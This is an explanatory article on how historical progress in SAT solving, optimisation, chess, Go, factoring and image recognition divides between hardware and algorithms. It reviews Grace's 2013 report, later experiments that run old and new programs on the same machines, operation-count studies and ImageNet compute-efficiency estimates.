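# How past AI progress has been divided between hardware and algorithms

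## Subtracting hardware from total progress: Katja Grace's six domains

A computer can solve a problem faster than its predecessor because it carries out more operations per second or because its program uses a better algorithm, a procedure that reaches the answer in fewer operations. Artificial intelligence has gained from both, and forecasters want to know how much each contributed, because hardware and algorithms may not keep improving at the same rate. Hardware progress is well documented, and its best-known trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The record for algorithms is patchier. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) was an early attempt to examine that record with AI in mind.

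### How to compute a share

Gains from hardware and gains from algorithms multiply. Suppose that over some period chips became 10 times faster, and programs became 100 times faster on any given chip. A task then finishes 1,000 times sooner. In plain numbers there is no sensible way to split the 1,000, since 10 and 100 do not add up to it. Their logarithms do add up: the logarithm of 10 is 1, that of 100 is 2, and that of 1,000 is 3. On a log scale, then, the algorithmic share is two thirds. If A is the speed-up from algorithms and H the speed-up from hardware,

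algorithmic share = log A / (log A + log H)

A share computed this way depends on the scale used to measure progress. People rate chess programs in points and image classifiers by percentage accuracy, and either scale may give a different split from the logarithm of speed. Grace similarly noted that as a chess program's speed keeps doubling, its rating rises linearly while the number of positions it examines grows exponentially.

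"Hardware" is also ambiguous. It can mean faster chips or more computing, which anyone with money can get by buying more chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimated that the compute used to train leading models (the total number of arithmetic operations) has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. Chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training runs by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips supplied only about a quarter of the growth. A study that subtracts Moore's law from total progress and credits algorithms with the remainder would credit them with most of the effect of the extra spending. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) cited a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, and put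 the gain from Moore's law between 2012 and 2019 at 11-fold.

Grace's shares do not transfer directly to the training of neural networks, because nearly all her speed and game data concern running a program. The chess programs in her data, for example, use their compute during the game, searching through possible moves. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted against many examples, needs a large amount of compute once, for training, and then much less each time someone uses it. A new algorithm can reduce the compute needed for one of these stages without reducing it for the other. Hernandez and Brown measured training, because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what those systems cost to run.

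### Purpose and method

Grace wrote the report as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to know what might happen after machines reach human-level intelligence. Such machines could work on their own software, and each improvement might speed up the next, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably take between six months and five years to become twice as good, an explosion might take about that long. She also cared whether progress was smooth or came in large jumps, since large jumps would let one lucky group pull far ahead of its rivals. She added that history might be a poor guide to the rate, because machine researchers could be more productive than human ones and would probably attract more investment.

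MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, defined algorithmic progress as better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware. But in most historical records the hardware is not held fixed, and in many it is not specified. Grace therefore took the overall progress in a domain, subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution, and attributed the remainder to software. The hardware estimate assumed that developers generally used up-to-date machines. The weakness of this method is that any error in the hardware estimate causes an equal and opposite error in the estimate for algorithms. Hernandez and Brown, reviewing the report seven years later, thought that most of its estimates required "substantial amounts of judgment".

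Grace's report covers Boolean satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. It gives an estimate of hardware's share of progress only for chess, Go and some of the physics simulations, and in each case the estimate is about half.

### SAT solving and operations research

Solving a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem means determining whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs, and the solvers' developers have held regular competitions since 2002. Grace used the results for 2007, 2009 and 2011, which comprised 190,074 timings on 3,015 problems. She did not need to subtract hardware gains, because the organisers used the same type of machine in 2007 and 2009, then moved in 2011 to a newer processor with a slightly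 lower clock speed and more memory. Nearly all the improvement must therefore have come from the programs.

For problems that came from industry or were written by hand, Grace compared the best time on each problem in one competition with the best time two years later. The later time averaged 65% of the earlier one, a reduction of 19% a year. The annual reduction was 13% from 2007 to 2009 and 36% from 2009 to 2011. Times fell most on hard problems, by 24% a year for those that had first taken more than 100 seconds, compared with 9% for those that had taken less than a second. Randomly generated problems changed from one competition to the next, so Grace compared percentiles of the solving times for each problem type. The annual reduction was 12% at the 25th percentile and 29% at the 75th.

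Grace nevertheless puts the improvement at "5–15% per year, depending on the type of problem" in her summary, and at about 10% in her conclusion. Of the three pooled figures in the tables, only the 12% falls inside that range. She did not explain the gap, and she thought her averaging method for the industrial and handwritten problems understated progress, because it gave too much weight to problems that someone had happened to solve unusually quickly the first time. The tables are the better guide. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) later went further back and found that modern solvers on a 1999 computer did slightly better than old solvers on a 2019 one.

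Operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, had the fastest rates of progress in the report. Linear programming finds the best value of a quantity, such as cost, subject to linear constraints. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Grace reported tests of 1991 to 2007 versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on 1,852 real-world mixed-integer problems, apparently all on one machine. Speed roughly doubled every year. The data came from Robert Bixby, whose *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) put the cumulative gain at about 29,500 times. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that Bixby ran Gurobi, a company that sells such solvers, and had a reason to show large gains. They also noted that the test understated the gains by cutting off every run at 30,000 seconds,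 when early versions would have needed longer.

Grace had less evidence for other optimisation problems. For instance, the scores on a set of employee-scheduling benchmarks came from papers by researchers who had used whatever computers were standard at the time.

### Chess and Go

Chess is the domain where hardware's contribution actually has to be subtracted from total progress. Chess programs and human players have Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points over many games, and one rated 200 points above should score about 76%. Grace found that the best chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades.

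Dividing those 50 points between hardware and algorithms requires knowing how many points faster hardware adds, and the evidence on that is poor. The oldest comes from the 1970s, when Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other that differed only in search depth. Each extra level of moves added about 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. In a 1991 book, Levy and Newborn estimated that a program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper. Together, these figures imply about 77 points per doubling of speed.

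Newer evidence suggested a smaller gain from doubling processor speed. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which publishes a rating list, moved its tests to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points. From other comparisons, Grace estimated that each doubling in the number of machines added 30 to 60 points and the new operating system about 30, which left 0 to 30 points for the doubling of processor speed. (The high estimate for the extra cores would make the remainder negative.) Chess programmers on internet forums commonly estimated that doubling processor speed added 60 points.

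The last figure needed is how often processor speed doubled. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), computer performance had by some measures grown tenfold every five years for two decades, or doubled about every 18 months. As an illustration, the table below applies doubling times of 18 and 24 months to the 50 points a year. Grace did not publish the calculation in this form.

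| Elo points per doubling of speed | Algorithmic share, speed doubling every 18 months | Algorithmic share, speed doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 60% | 70% |
| 60 | 20% | 40% |
| 77 | none | 23% |

If a doubling adds 30 points and takes 18 months, for example, hardware adds 20 points a year and software the other 30. Every figure in the left-hand column has some support, and across them the share of progress due to algorithms ranges from all to none. Grace called the estimates "very noisy" and said only that they were consistent with hardware accounting for about half. With a doubling every 18 months, hardware would account for exactly half if each doubling added 37.5 points.

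The low end of the table is the easiest to rule out. Levy and Newborn had argued that each level of search added through better hardware between 1978 and 1989 went with a 200-point rise in the best programs' ratings. Grace objected that this would leave roughly zero software progress in eleven years. She had direct evidence that software does improve, because a 2006 version of the program Rybka rated about 200 points below a later version on equivalent hardware. But on several lists, nearly all the progress since 2006 came in one jump around 2008, when a new version of Rybka appeared. The Swedish association introduced Rybka and its new machines at the same time, but two other lists showed the jump without a change of hardware, so part of it was certainly software.

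Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is the unit players use to measure rank and handicap. To estimate the effect of hardware, Grace used experiments that gave a program more and more simulated games to play before each move. In the middle of the range, doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points, enough for a program to beat a copy with half the computation about 65% of the time. The gain shrank with each further doubling. She judged this consistent with hardware supplying around half of the progress. Her estimate is harder to check than the one for chess, because she measured progress in stones and the effect of hardware in Elo points, and gave no conversion between them. Many of the programs had also played on an internet server where their owners could use any hardware, and owners tended to use stronger machines for important competitions.

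### Physics, factoring and machine learning

For physics, Grace relied mainly on one chart, from a 2004 report on large-scale scientific simulation. It showed the effective speed of magnetic fusion simulations, which had gained about as much from better methods as from better computers. Algorithms contributed more in another of the report's examples, a class of simulations of magnetic materials. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped these up by three orders of magnitude and better algorithms by a further seven, an algorithmic share of 70%. Grace thought the examples had probably been chosen to display progress, since the report was meant to win support for such projects.

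Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. The record had risen from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, or roughly 5.5 digits a year. But the computation behind the records had grown about ten-thousand-fold since 1990. It is measured in units such as years of work by a processor of a fixed speed, so the growth combines faster chips, more chips and longer runs. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, one would need to know how many more digits the old methods could have reached with 10,000 times the computation. Grace could not find a reasonable figure, and she left the hardware share open.

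Progress in machine learning was hard to divide because researchers reported accuracy on tasks such as speech transcription, translation and object recognition, and the 2013 data gave no way to convert a point of accuracy into an amount of computing. Accuracy in parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar, rose from between 60% and 77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but only to about 93% by 2008. Grace described the general pattern as steeply diminishing returns in percentage terms, though she warned that a point gained near the top may be worth far more than one gained lower down. Training data also contributed to progress, and a split between hardware and algorithms leaves it out. In two transcription studies, errors fell by a constant amount each time the researchers multiplied the quantity of data.

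One result in the report already broke the pattern. In October 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team won the ImageNet image recognition contest with about 15% error, while everyone else had about 25%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, attributed the win to an old method, a very efficient implementation on graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks. It would be hard to say how much of the win came from hardware. The slowdown also did not last. *Trends in algorithmic progress*, an AI Impacts web page that reproduces Grace's findings, notes that machine learning had sped up markedly by 2017.

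### The headline figure

Grace found that, overall, gains from algorithms had been "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large as those from hardware". These percentages are relative to hardware gains, but readers can easily mistake them for shares of total progress. If hardware contributed 1 unit of progress, algorithms contributed 0.5 to 1 unit, so the algorithmic share of the total was between one third (0.5 out of 1.5) and one half (1 out of 2).

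The headline is a judgement about several domains together, and the rates for individual domains vary more widely. Suppose, again as an illustration, that hardware doubles in speed every 18 months. Algorithms would then account for only 10% to 26% of total progress in SAT solving if solvers need 5% to 15% less time each year, or 31% at the 19% reduction in Grace's table. For mixed-integer solvers that double in speed every year, the share would be 60%. AI Impacts repeats the headline "with low confidence". A more recent review in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also puts algorithms on par with hardware across computer science, with wide variation between domains. However, it draws partly on the same fields, including linear programming, SAT solving and games, so it is not a fully independent check.

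### Selection of fast-improving problems

Grace warned that her domains might mislead. People tend to discuss problems on which progress has been striking, and those who write about a field often want to make a case for it. Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about, especially when researchers use the measurements to guide their work. She advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic, and trusting competitions, whose organisers choose the problems in advance, more than surveys whose writers choose them afterwards. In her SAT data, for example, a collection put together to illustrate fast progress includes a problem whose solution time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, far faster than the rate in the competition tables.

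The most widely quoted comparison of the period has this fault. In December 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote in *Designing a Digital Future* that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its numerical evidence came from Martin Grötschel, a German optimisation expert. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve by linear programming in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is about 43 million times faster. Processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000, so the algorithmic share was 61% on a logarithmic scale.

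Bixby's slides describe what appears to be the underlying test. On a single machine, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve a planning model with 401,640 constraints, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, a speed-up of about 43,500 times. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years, so the famous figure looks like an extrapolation from that run. The algorithmic speed-up was measured, but on only one model. Grace included the example but thought it very likely that someone had chosen it to show large speed-ups. She also cited another series of Bixby's, seemingly for a class of linear programs, in which algorithms improved by a factor of 3,300 and hardware by a factor of 1,600, making the algorithmic share 52%. That series showed little further algorithmic progress between 2004 and 2011.

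Broader samples have since given lower figures for linear programming. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that computers had become about 20 times faster over the period, while algorithms had improved about 9 times for linear programs and 50 times for mixed-integer ones, making algorithms' share of total progress 42% and 57% respectively. Both estimates leave out the many problems that the old solvers could not finish in a reasonable time, and Koch and colleagues warned that an experimenter could produce any speed-up by adding such problems and allowing longer runs. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that the advisers had generalised from linear solvers alone, and found little or no improvement in around half of the algorithm families they examined.

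Grace regarded her report as preliminary, "a collection of first glances". She proposed, as one next step, obtaining the historical programs and running them on modern machines, which would measure software's contribution directly, without the guess about hardware.

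## Measuring algorithms directly: swapped programs and operation counts

Researchers have since compared old and new chess engines, optimisation solvers and SAT solvers by running both versions on the same machine, the kind of comparison Grace proposed. Another approach is to count the operations each algorithm performs, which doesn't require a machine. Neither method yields a single figure for algorithmic progress, because a better algorithm usually saves a larger fraction of the work on larger problems, and people attempt larger problems when they have faster machines.

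### Swapping chess engines

This happens in chess programs. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play does about 35 times as much work for each extra move it looks ahead. Alpha-beta pruning, an old technique that skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, at best reduces that multiplier to its square root, or about 6, as Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. It therefore reduces the work by a factor of up to about 1,200 for a program looking four moves ahead, and up to about 1.5 million for one looking eight moves ahead. The same technique saves more on a faster machine because the machine can search deeper.

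In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an experiment to deal with this. He wanted to know how quickly AI software might improve if investment in it grew enormously, and he offered up to $10,000 for a convincing result. The experiment consists of two matches:

- **Old hardware.** The old engine plays on a computer of its own era, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until the two are equally strong. The size of the cut measures absolute improvement at the task for which programmers designed the old engine.
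- **New hardware.** The new engine plays on a modern computer, and the old engine gets more and more compute until it catches up. The size of the increase measures absolute improvement plus adaptation, the extra gain from designing software for bigger machines.

In Christiano's invented example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old computer's compute, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's. The absolute improvement is then 100-fold, and adaptation adds another factor of 100. Christiano pointed out that comparing engines on old hardware understates progress if programmers have stopped writing engines for small machines. Modern engines may also rely on opening books, endgame tables and rules of thumb that took large computers to produce, which would make human research look more productive than it was.

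Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, attempted the new-hardware match. He first tried Rebel 6, a 1990s engine, against Stockfish, a leading open-source one. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the gap was clearly large, but he couldn't measure it. Based on the engines' ratings, he expected one draw in about 2,200 games. He then chose two engines closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021, and gave the older one more computing time. It needed about 32 times the compute to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, the best speed available from a processor costing less than about $1,000 rose roughly 8-fold, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. Since 32 is five doublings and 8 is three, software accounted for five of the eight doublings, an algorithmic share of 63%.

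Elo ratings give a different split. Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points when given 8 times the compute. The two versions are 379 points apart on a rating list that covers many engines, but 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, which pit new versions against old ones and exaggerate the differences. Hippke divided 189 by each gap and concluded that compute explains 50% or 30% of progress, respectively. Both percentages are probably too high, because the gaps appear to compare the two programs on similar hardware. If so, they measure only software progress, and the 189 points from hardware should be added to get the total. Compute's share would then be 33% or 23%.

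Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, though he expected the result to hold for longer ones. A more serious complication is that Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since version 12. Training that network took compute, so counting only the compute used during play attributes the network's whole benefit to software.

Christiano made his own comparison from Hippke's data, avoiding the neural network by comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with Stockfish 8, from 2016. He estimated that Stockfish 8 could have won that championship with about one fiftieth of Fritz's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. On a log scale, algorithms therefore account for at most 36% of the improvement. But Christiano thought software was much more important for reaching the 2015 standard of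 play, because the old programs basically cannot reach it with any amount of compute.

According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), Tom Adamczewski (2022) held clock speed fixed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software in the history of computer chess. That puts the algorithmic share at about one third, somewhat below Grace's very rough estimate of half.

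These results conflict less than they seem to. Hippke measured how much compute an old program needs to reach a modern standard, while Christiano's 50-fold figure is how much less compute a modern program needs to reach an old standard. Software improved by about 54% a year in Hippke's test and only about 20% a year in Christiano's. The tests also cover different periods. Hardware speed doubled three times in Hippke's eight years, but at least ten times in the two decades after Fritz's victory.

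The Elo scale widens the difference further. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Hippke put the gain from doubling compute at about 300 points for an engine with very little compute, about 70 in the range where engines usually operate, and 30 after about ten doublings. Hardware therefore adds many more points in a history that begins with slow machines than in a comparison of recent engines. This may explain much of Adamczewski's result, although his choice of engines and machines could matter too.

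### Swapping solvers

Results for optimisation solvers also depend on how difficult the task is. Koch and colleagues ran solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on one modern computer and took the fastest of each generation on every problem. To measure the hardware's contribution, they ran the same old code on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and on the modern machine, and found an average speedup of 20-fold. The speedup ranged from about 15-fold to more than 45-fold across problems, and it halved when the processor's other cores were busy.

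The 50-fold figure for algorithmic progress on mixed-integer programs is based on the 105 problems, out of 339, that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. In the newest of the three problem collections, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149. If each failure is counted as a run that ended exactly at the time limit, the speed-up would be 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Faster hardware would not have helped the old solvers much, since giving them 12 times as long, 24 hours instead of 2, let them solve only 14 more problems.

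Some progress depends on hardware and algorithms together. In 2020, as far as Koch and colleagues knew, none of the leading solvers used graphics chips (GPUs). GPUs are better suited to calculations on dense tables of numbers than on the mostly empty tables in these problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes increasingly effective use of GPUs for linear programs. An experimenter who swaps in only the new chips or only the algorithms written for them will miss this gain, because it requires both.

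The SAT experiment by Fichte and colleagues shows this interaction because they ran both generations of solvers on both generations of computers. They gave each solver 15 minutes on each of 200 problems. The table shows, for each generation of solvers, how many problems at least one of its three solvers solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
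| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

New software alone increased the number of problems solved by 37, and so did new hardware alone. Together they increased it by 111. Software's contribution was therefore 37 on the old computer but 74 on the new one, and there is no neutral reason to prefer either. Even 74 may be too low, since the new solvers on the new computer had solved almost all the problems.

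The gain from newer hardware varied by solver. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer and only 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race but solved only 77 problems on the 1999 computer, the fewest of the three new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware, which would be adaptation in Christiano's sense. The set-up also limited how much hardware could contribute. Every solver had 512 megabytes of memory on either machine, and the researchers left out many recent competition problems because they were too large for the old computer.

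SAT solvers have improved since then, according to *The SAT Museum* (2023). The paper compares competition winners from 1992 onwards and disputes the view that the field has had no major breakthrough in two decades.

### Counting operations

Swapping requires old programs that still run. Fichte and colleagues found that the source code of siege seemed to be lost, and they could not get BerkMin, another successful solver of its time, to run on a modern operating system. Counting operations avoids this problem because it requires only a published description of the algorithm. It also allows a much broader sample, which Sherry and Thompson wanted in order to test the 2010 presidential advisers' claim about algorithms.

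They took 57 textbooks from 11 areas of computer science, one per area for each decade since the 1960s where such a book existed, and listed the problems the textbooks treated as important. They grouped all the algorithms that solve the same problem into an algorithm family, which gave 113 families, and traced improvements to each family through more than 1,137 research papers. They included only exact algorithms, which are guaranteed to find the correct or optimal answer to a precisely stated problem.

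An algorithm counted as an improvement if it had a better worst-case complexity, a formula for how the number of operations grows with the size of the input, n, in the least favourable case. An algorithm of complexity O(n²), for example, needs about four times as many operations when the input doubles. The gain from replacing one algorithm with another is

improvement = operations of the old algorithm at size n / operations of the new algorithm at size n

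To get a yearly rate over t years, Sherry and Thompson took the t-th root of this ratio and subtracted 1. They compared the rates with the growth of processor performance from 1978 to 2017 on SPECint, a standard set of test programs.

The ratio of operation counts depends on the input size, n. For example, one family of algorithms finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The brute-force algorithm of 1977 has complexity O(n³), and by 1982 Kadane had found one of complexity O(n). The improvement is a factor of n², which is a million for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillion for a list of a million. Nobody has improved the complexity since. Algorithm families tend to improve in rare, large jumps, while hardware progress was much smoother, and a yearly average hides this difference.

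Across 110 families with comparable formulas, the results were as follows:

| Size of input | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

In the median family, algorithms improved faster than hardware only at an input size of about 1.06 trillion. Nearly half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large inputs. Some of these may already have had the best possible algorithm, and others may have attracted little research. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, generally because they moved from an algorithm whose work grows exponentially with input size n to one whose work grows as a power of n. In 1971 alone, the work needed to build an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking up items quickly, went from exponential to O(n log n),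 an improvement that no plausible growth in hardware could have matched on large inputs.

### Where the count goes wrong

Complexity formulas leave out constant multipliers, so an algorithm that takes 4n steps and one that takes 4,000n steps are both O(n). If better complexity usually came with a larger constant, the method would exaggerate progress. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the number of steps, constants included, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found nearly the same improvements as from the formulas alone. The check is reassuring for most textbook algorithms, but it may miss the worst cases, because the constants of complicated algorithms are harder to work out. For instance, the most advanced methods for multiplying matrices have constants so large that the researchers knew of no working implementation.

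A recent result in theoretical computer science shows how far complexity and practical speed can diverge. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes O(n²) time, and for decades researchers had improved on this only by factors that grow like powers of log n. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, reduced the exponent itself to 1.9992, using an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered and they simplified and strengthened. Theorists had widely assumed that no such algorithm existed, and the result also gives faster algorithms for many related problems.

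By the formula above, the improvement over the textbook algorithm is n² / n^1.9992, or n^0.0008. That is a gain of about 1.1% for a million numbers and 1.7% for a billion. A twofold gain would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. The older savings are larger at any realistic size, since a single factor of log n (in base 2) is about 20 for a million numbers. Even the 1.1% is nominal, because the formula leaves out constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as "enormous". They consider the algorithm potentially impractical in its current form, though they expect better exponents.

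Worst-case formulas can also leave out progress that users would notice. Sherry and Thompson assigned no effective improvement to any family that moved from one exponential algorithm to another, reasoning that large inputs remained impossible to solve. SAT in its general form is still exponential in the worst case. Brute force takes about 2^n steps for n variables, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that nobody knows an algorithm that takes even 1.99999^n. Sherry and Thompson's method would therefore show no progress on SAT, yet on the 2019 computer the newer solvers solved 198 problems, while the older ones solved 124. Real problems are rarely worst cases, and solver developers have become better at exploiting their structure.

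### Does the count apply to machine learning?

Sherry and Thompson suggested that algorithmic progress has been particularly important in fields with large datasets, such as machine learning. Their data only weakly support this, because they excluded problems without provably correct answers, such as finding the edges of objects in an image, and most of what neural networks do is of this kind. The data do include some exact procedures used in machine learning. For example, finding the nearest neighbour of a point improved 15-fold for 100 points and about 4 million-fold for 100 million.

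Training a neural network is a different kind of task. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that nobody can generally derive how many training steps a network needs to reach a given level of performance. What one can calculate is the compute of a training run whose length is already known:

training compute = 3 × operations to process one example × number of examples × passes through the data

The factor of 3 arises because working out how to adjust the network's weights takes about twice as many operations as processing the example. The number of operations is already proportional to the number of examples, so a large dataset does not by itself allow the kind of saving that took the largest-sum problem from n³ to n. Progress has to come from reaching the same accuracy with a smaller network, fewer examples or fewer passes through the data, and only experiments can show how much of that has happened.

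The dependence on scale may carry over to neural networks even though the formulas do not. Erdil and Besiroglu compare newer network designs to an algorithm with better complexity but a large constant factor, which is slower than its predecessor on small inputs but faster on large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that a few changes whose benefit grows with training compute may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency.

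## Dividing gains in image recognition between algorithms, compute and data

Nobody can calculate from theory how much training a neural network needs, so researchers have to train old and new networks themselves or analyse published results. Image recognition suits both approaches because researchers tested their networks on the same collection of labelled photographs, ImageNet, for about a decade.

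### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown trained their own copy of AlexNet, the network Geoffrey Hinton's team used to win the 2012 ImageNet contest. Their copy put the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They then trained newer designs themselves, mostly with public code and its suggested settings, and counted the compute each one used to reach the same accuracy.

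AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images and, according to a table published by OpenAI, 3.1 teraflop/s-days of compute. (A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day.) EfficientNet, from 2019, took 4 passes and 0.069 teraflop/s-days to match AlexNet's accuracy. The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

EfficientNet halved the number of operations per pass relative to AlexNet, so most of its saving came from needing fewer passes. ShuffleNet, from 2017, had reduced computation by a factor of 21, with about 4 times fewer passes and 5.5 times fewer operations per pass. Hernandez and Brown credited several design changes, such as batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range during training, but did not measure how much each contributed. Some of the saving came from choosing a suitable network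 size. Shrinking ResNet-50, a network from 2015, made it 2.1 times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy.

The 44-fold figure also depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its training had ended there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The usual schedule makes the adjustments to a network's weights ten times smaller after 30 passes, and many of the newer networks matched AlexNet's accuracy at exactly pass 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced this sudden cut with a gradual one, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

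They thought the 44-fold figure probably understated overall progress. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, so nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to do so, and the figure leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. But it also leaves out the compute used in the automated search that helped produce EfficientNet's design, because the 0.069 teraflop/s-days counted for EfficientNet cover only the final training run.

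### The choice of target

Erdil and Besiroglu objected that the halving time depends on the target accuracy. Old networks can reach a low target with moderately more compute, which makes algorithms look less important. They may be unable to reach a very high target with any amount of compute, and then algorithms get nearly all the credit. Their estimates for several targets are below. Accuracy here counts only a network's single best guess, and AlexNet scores about 63%.

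| Target accuracy | Halving time of the compute needed (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The longest halving time is more than ten times the shortest, but nearly all of the difference arises above 80% accuracy. The numbers appear to be predictions from Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical model, so they illustrate the objection more than they prove it. Hernandez and Brown had tried a second target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and were surprised to find a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet.

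The danger is greatest for targets close to the best performance any network can reach, which are usually the ones people care about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places AI models on a common scale of capability, still reports yearly compute savings that vary very widely across targets.

### An equation for accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore did not use a fixed target. They collected published results for 124 networks tested on ImageNet, taking at most three from any one paper. They excluded later re-implementations of old networks, whose reported accuracy they considered unreliable, and networks designed by automated search.

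Most of the papers did not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it. For some networks they counted the operations. For others they multiplied the training time by the number of chips, the chips' peak speed, and the fraction of that speed the chips achieved. When they couldn't find this fraction, they often assumed 30%.

They then fitted an equation that predicts a network's accuracy from its year, its compute and its number of training images:

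accuracy = S(C) × S(D), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The equation expresses compute and images as multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 operations and 1.28 million images. The full version adds a random error, because real networks score somewhat above or below the prediction.

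For AlexNet, the year terms and the logarithms are all zero. The predicted accuracy is S(0.889) × S(1.783) = 0.71 × 0.86 = 61%, close to the actual 63%. Ten times the compute in 2012 would raise the prediction to 66%. Five years of better algorithms, with AlexNet's original compute and images, would raise it to 73%.

Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of data limits what compute can achieve. Even with unlimited compute, S(C) cannot exceed 1, so a 2012 network trained on AlexNet's images could never score above 86%. This ceiling rises with the year and the number of images. When it passes a target, the compute required falls from infinite to large but finite, which is probably why the halving time drops so sharply for a target of 88%.

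### From coefficients to a doubling time

The coefficients also show how much compute a year of better algorithms is worth. One year raises C by 0.159, while doubling the compute raises it by 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. The time algorithms take to match a doubling of compute is therefore

0.154 × ln 2 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years, or about 8 months

Erdil and Besiroglu checked how much chance might have affected this estimate by bootstrapping, which means refitting the equation many times to random resamples of the data. The mean doubling time was 9 months, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months. Algorithms would multiply effective compute about 8-fold a year at the short end of that interval and about 1.4-fold at the long end.

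The paper's estimates also imply that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 2.7 a year, doubling it in a little over 8 months. The paper reports this growth as 100.96% a year, but that percentage is the estimated ratio of the year coefficient to the compute coefficient, so it describes growth in the natural logarithm of compute. The logarithm rises by 1.0096 a year, and e^1.0096 is about 2.7. The corresponding figure for data is 37.64%, or about 1.5-fold growth a year, but its interval runs from −47% to 134%, so the study found no clear sign that newer algorithms performed better with the same images.

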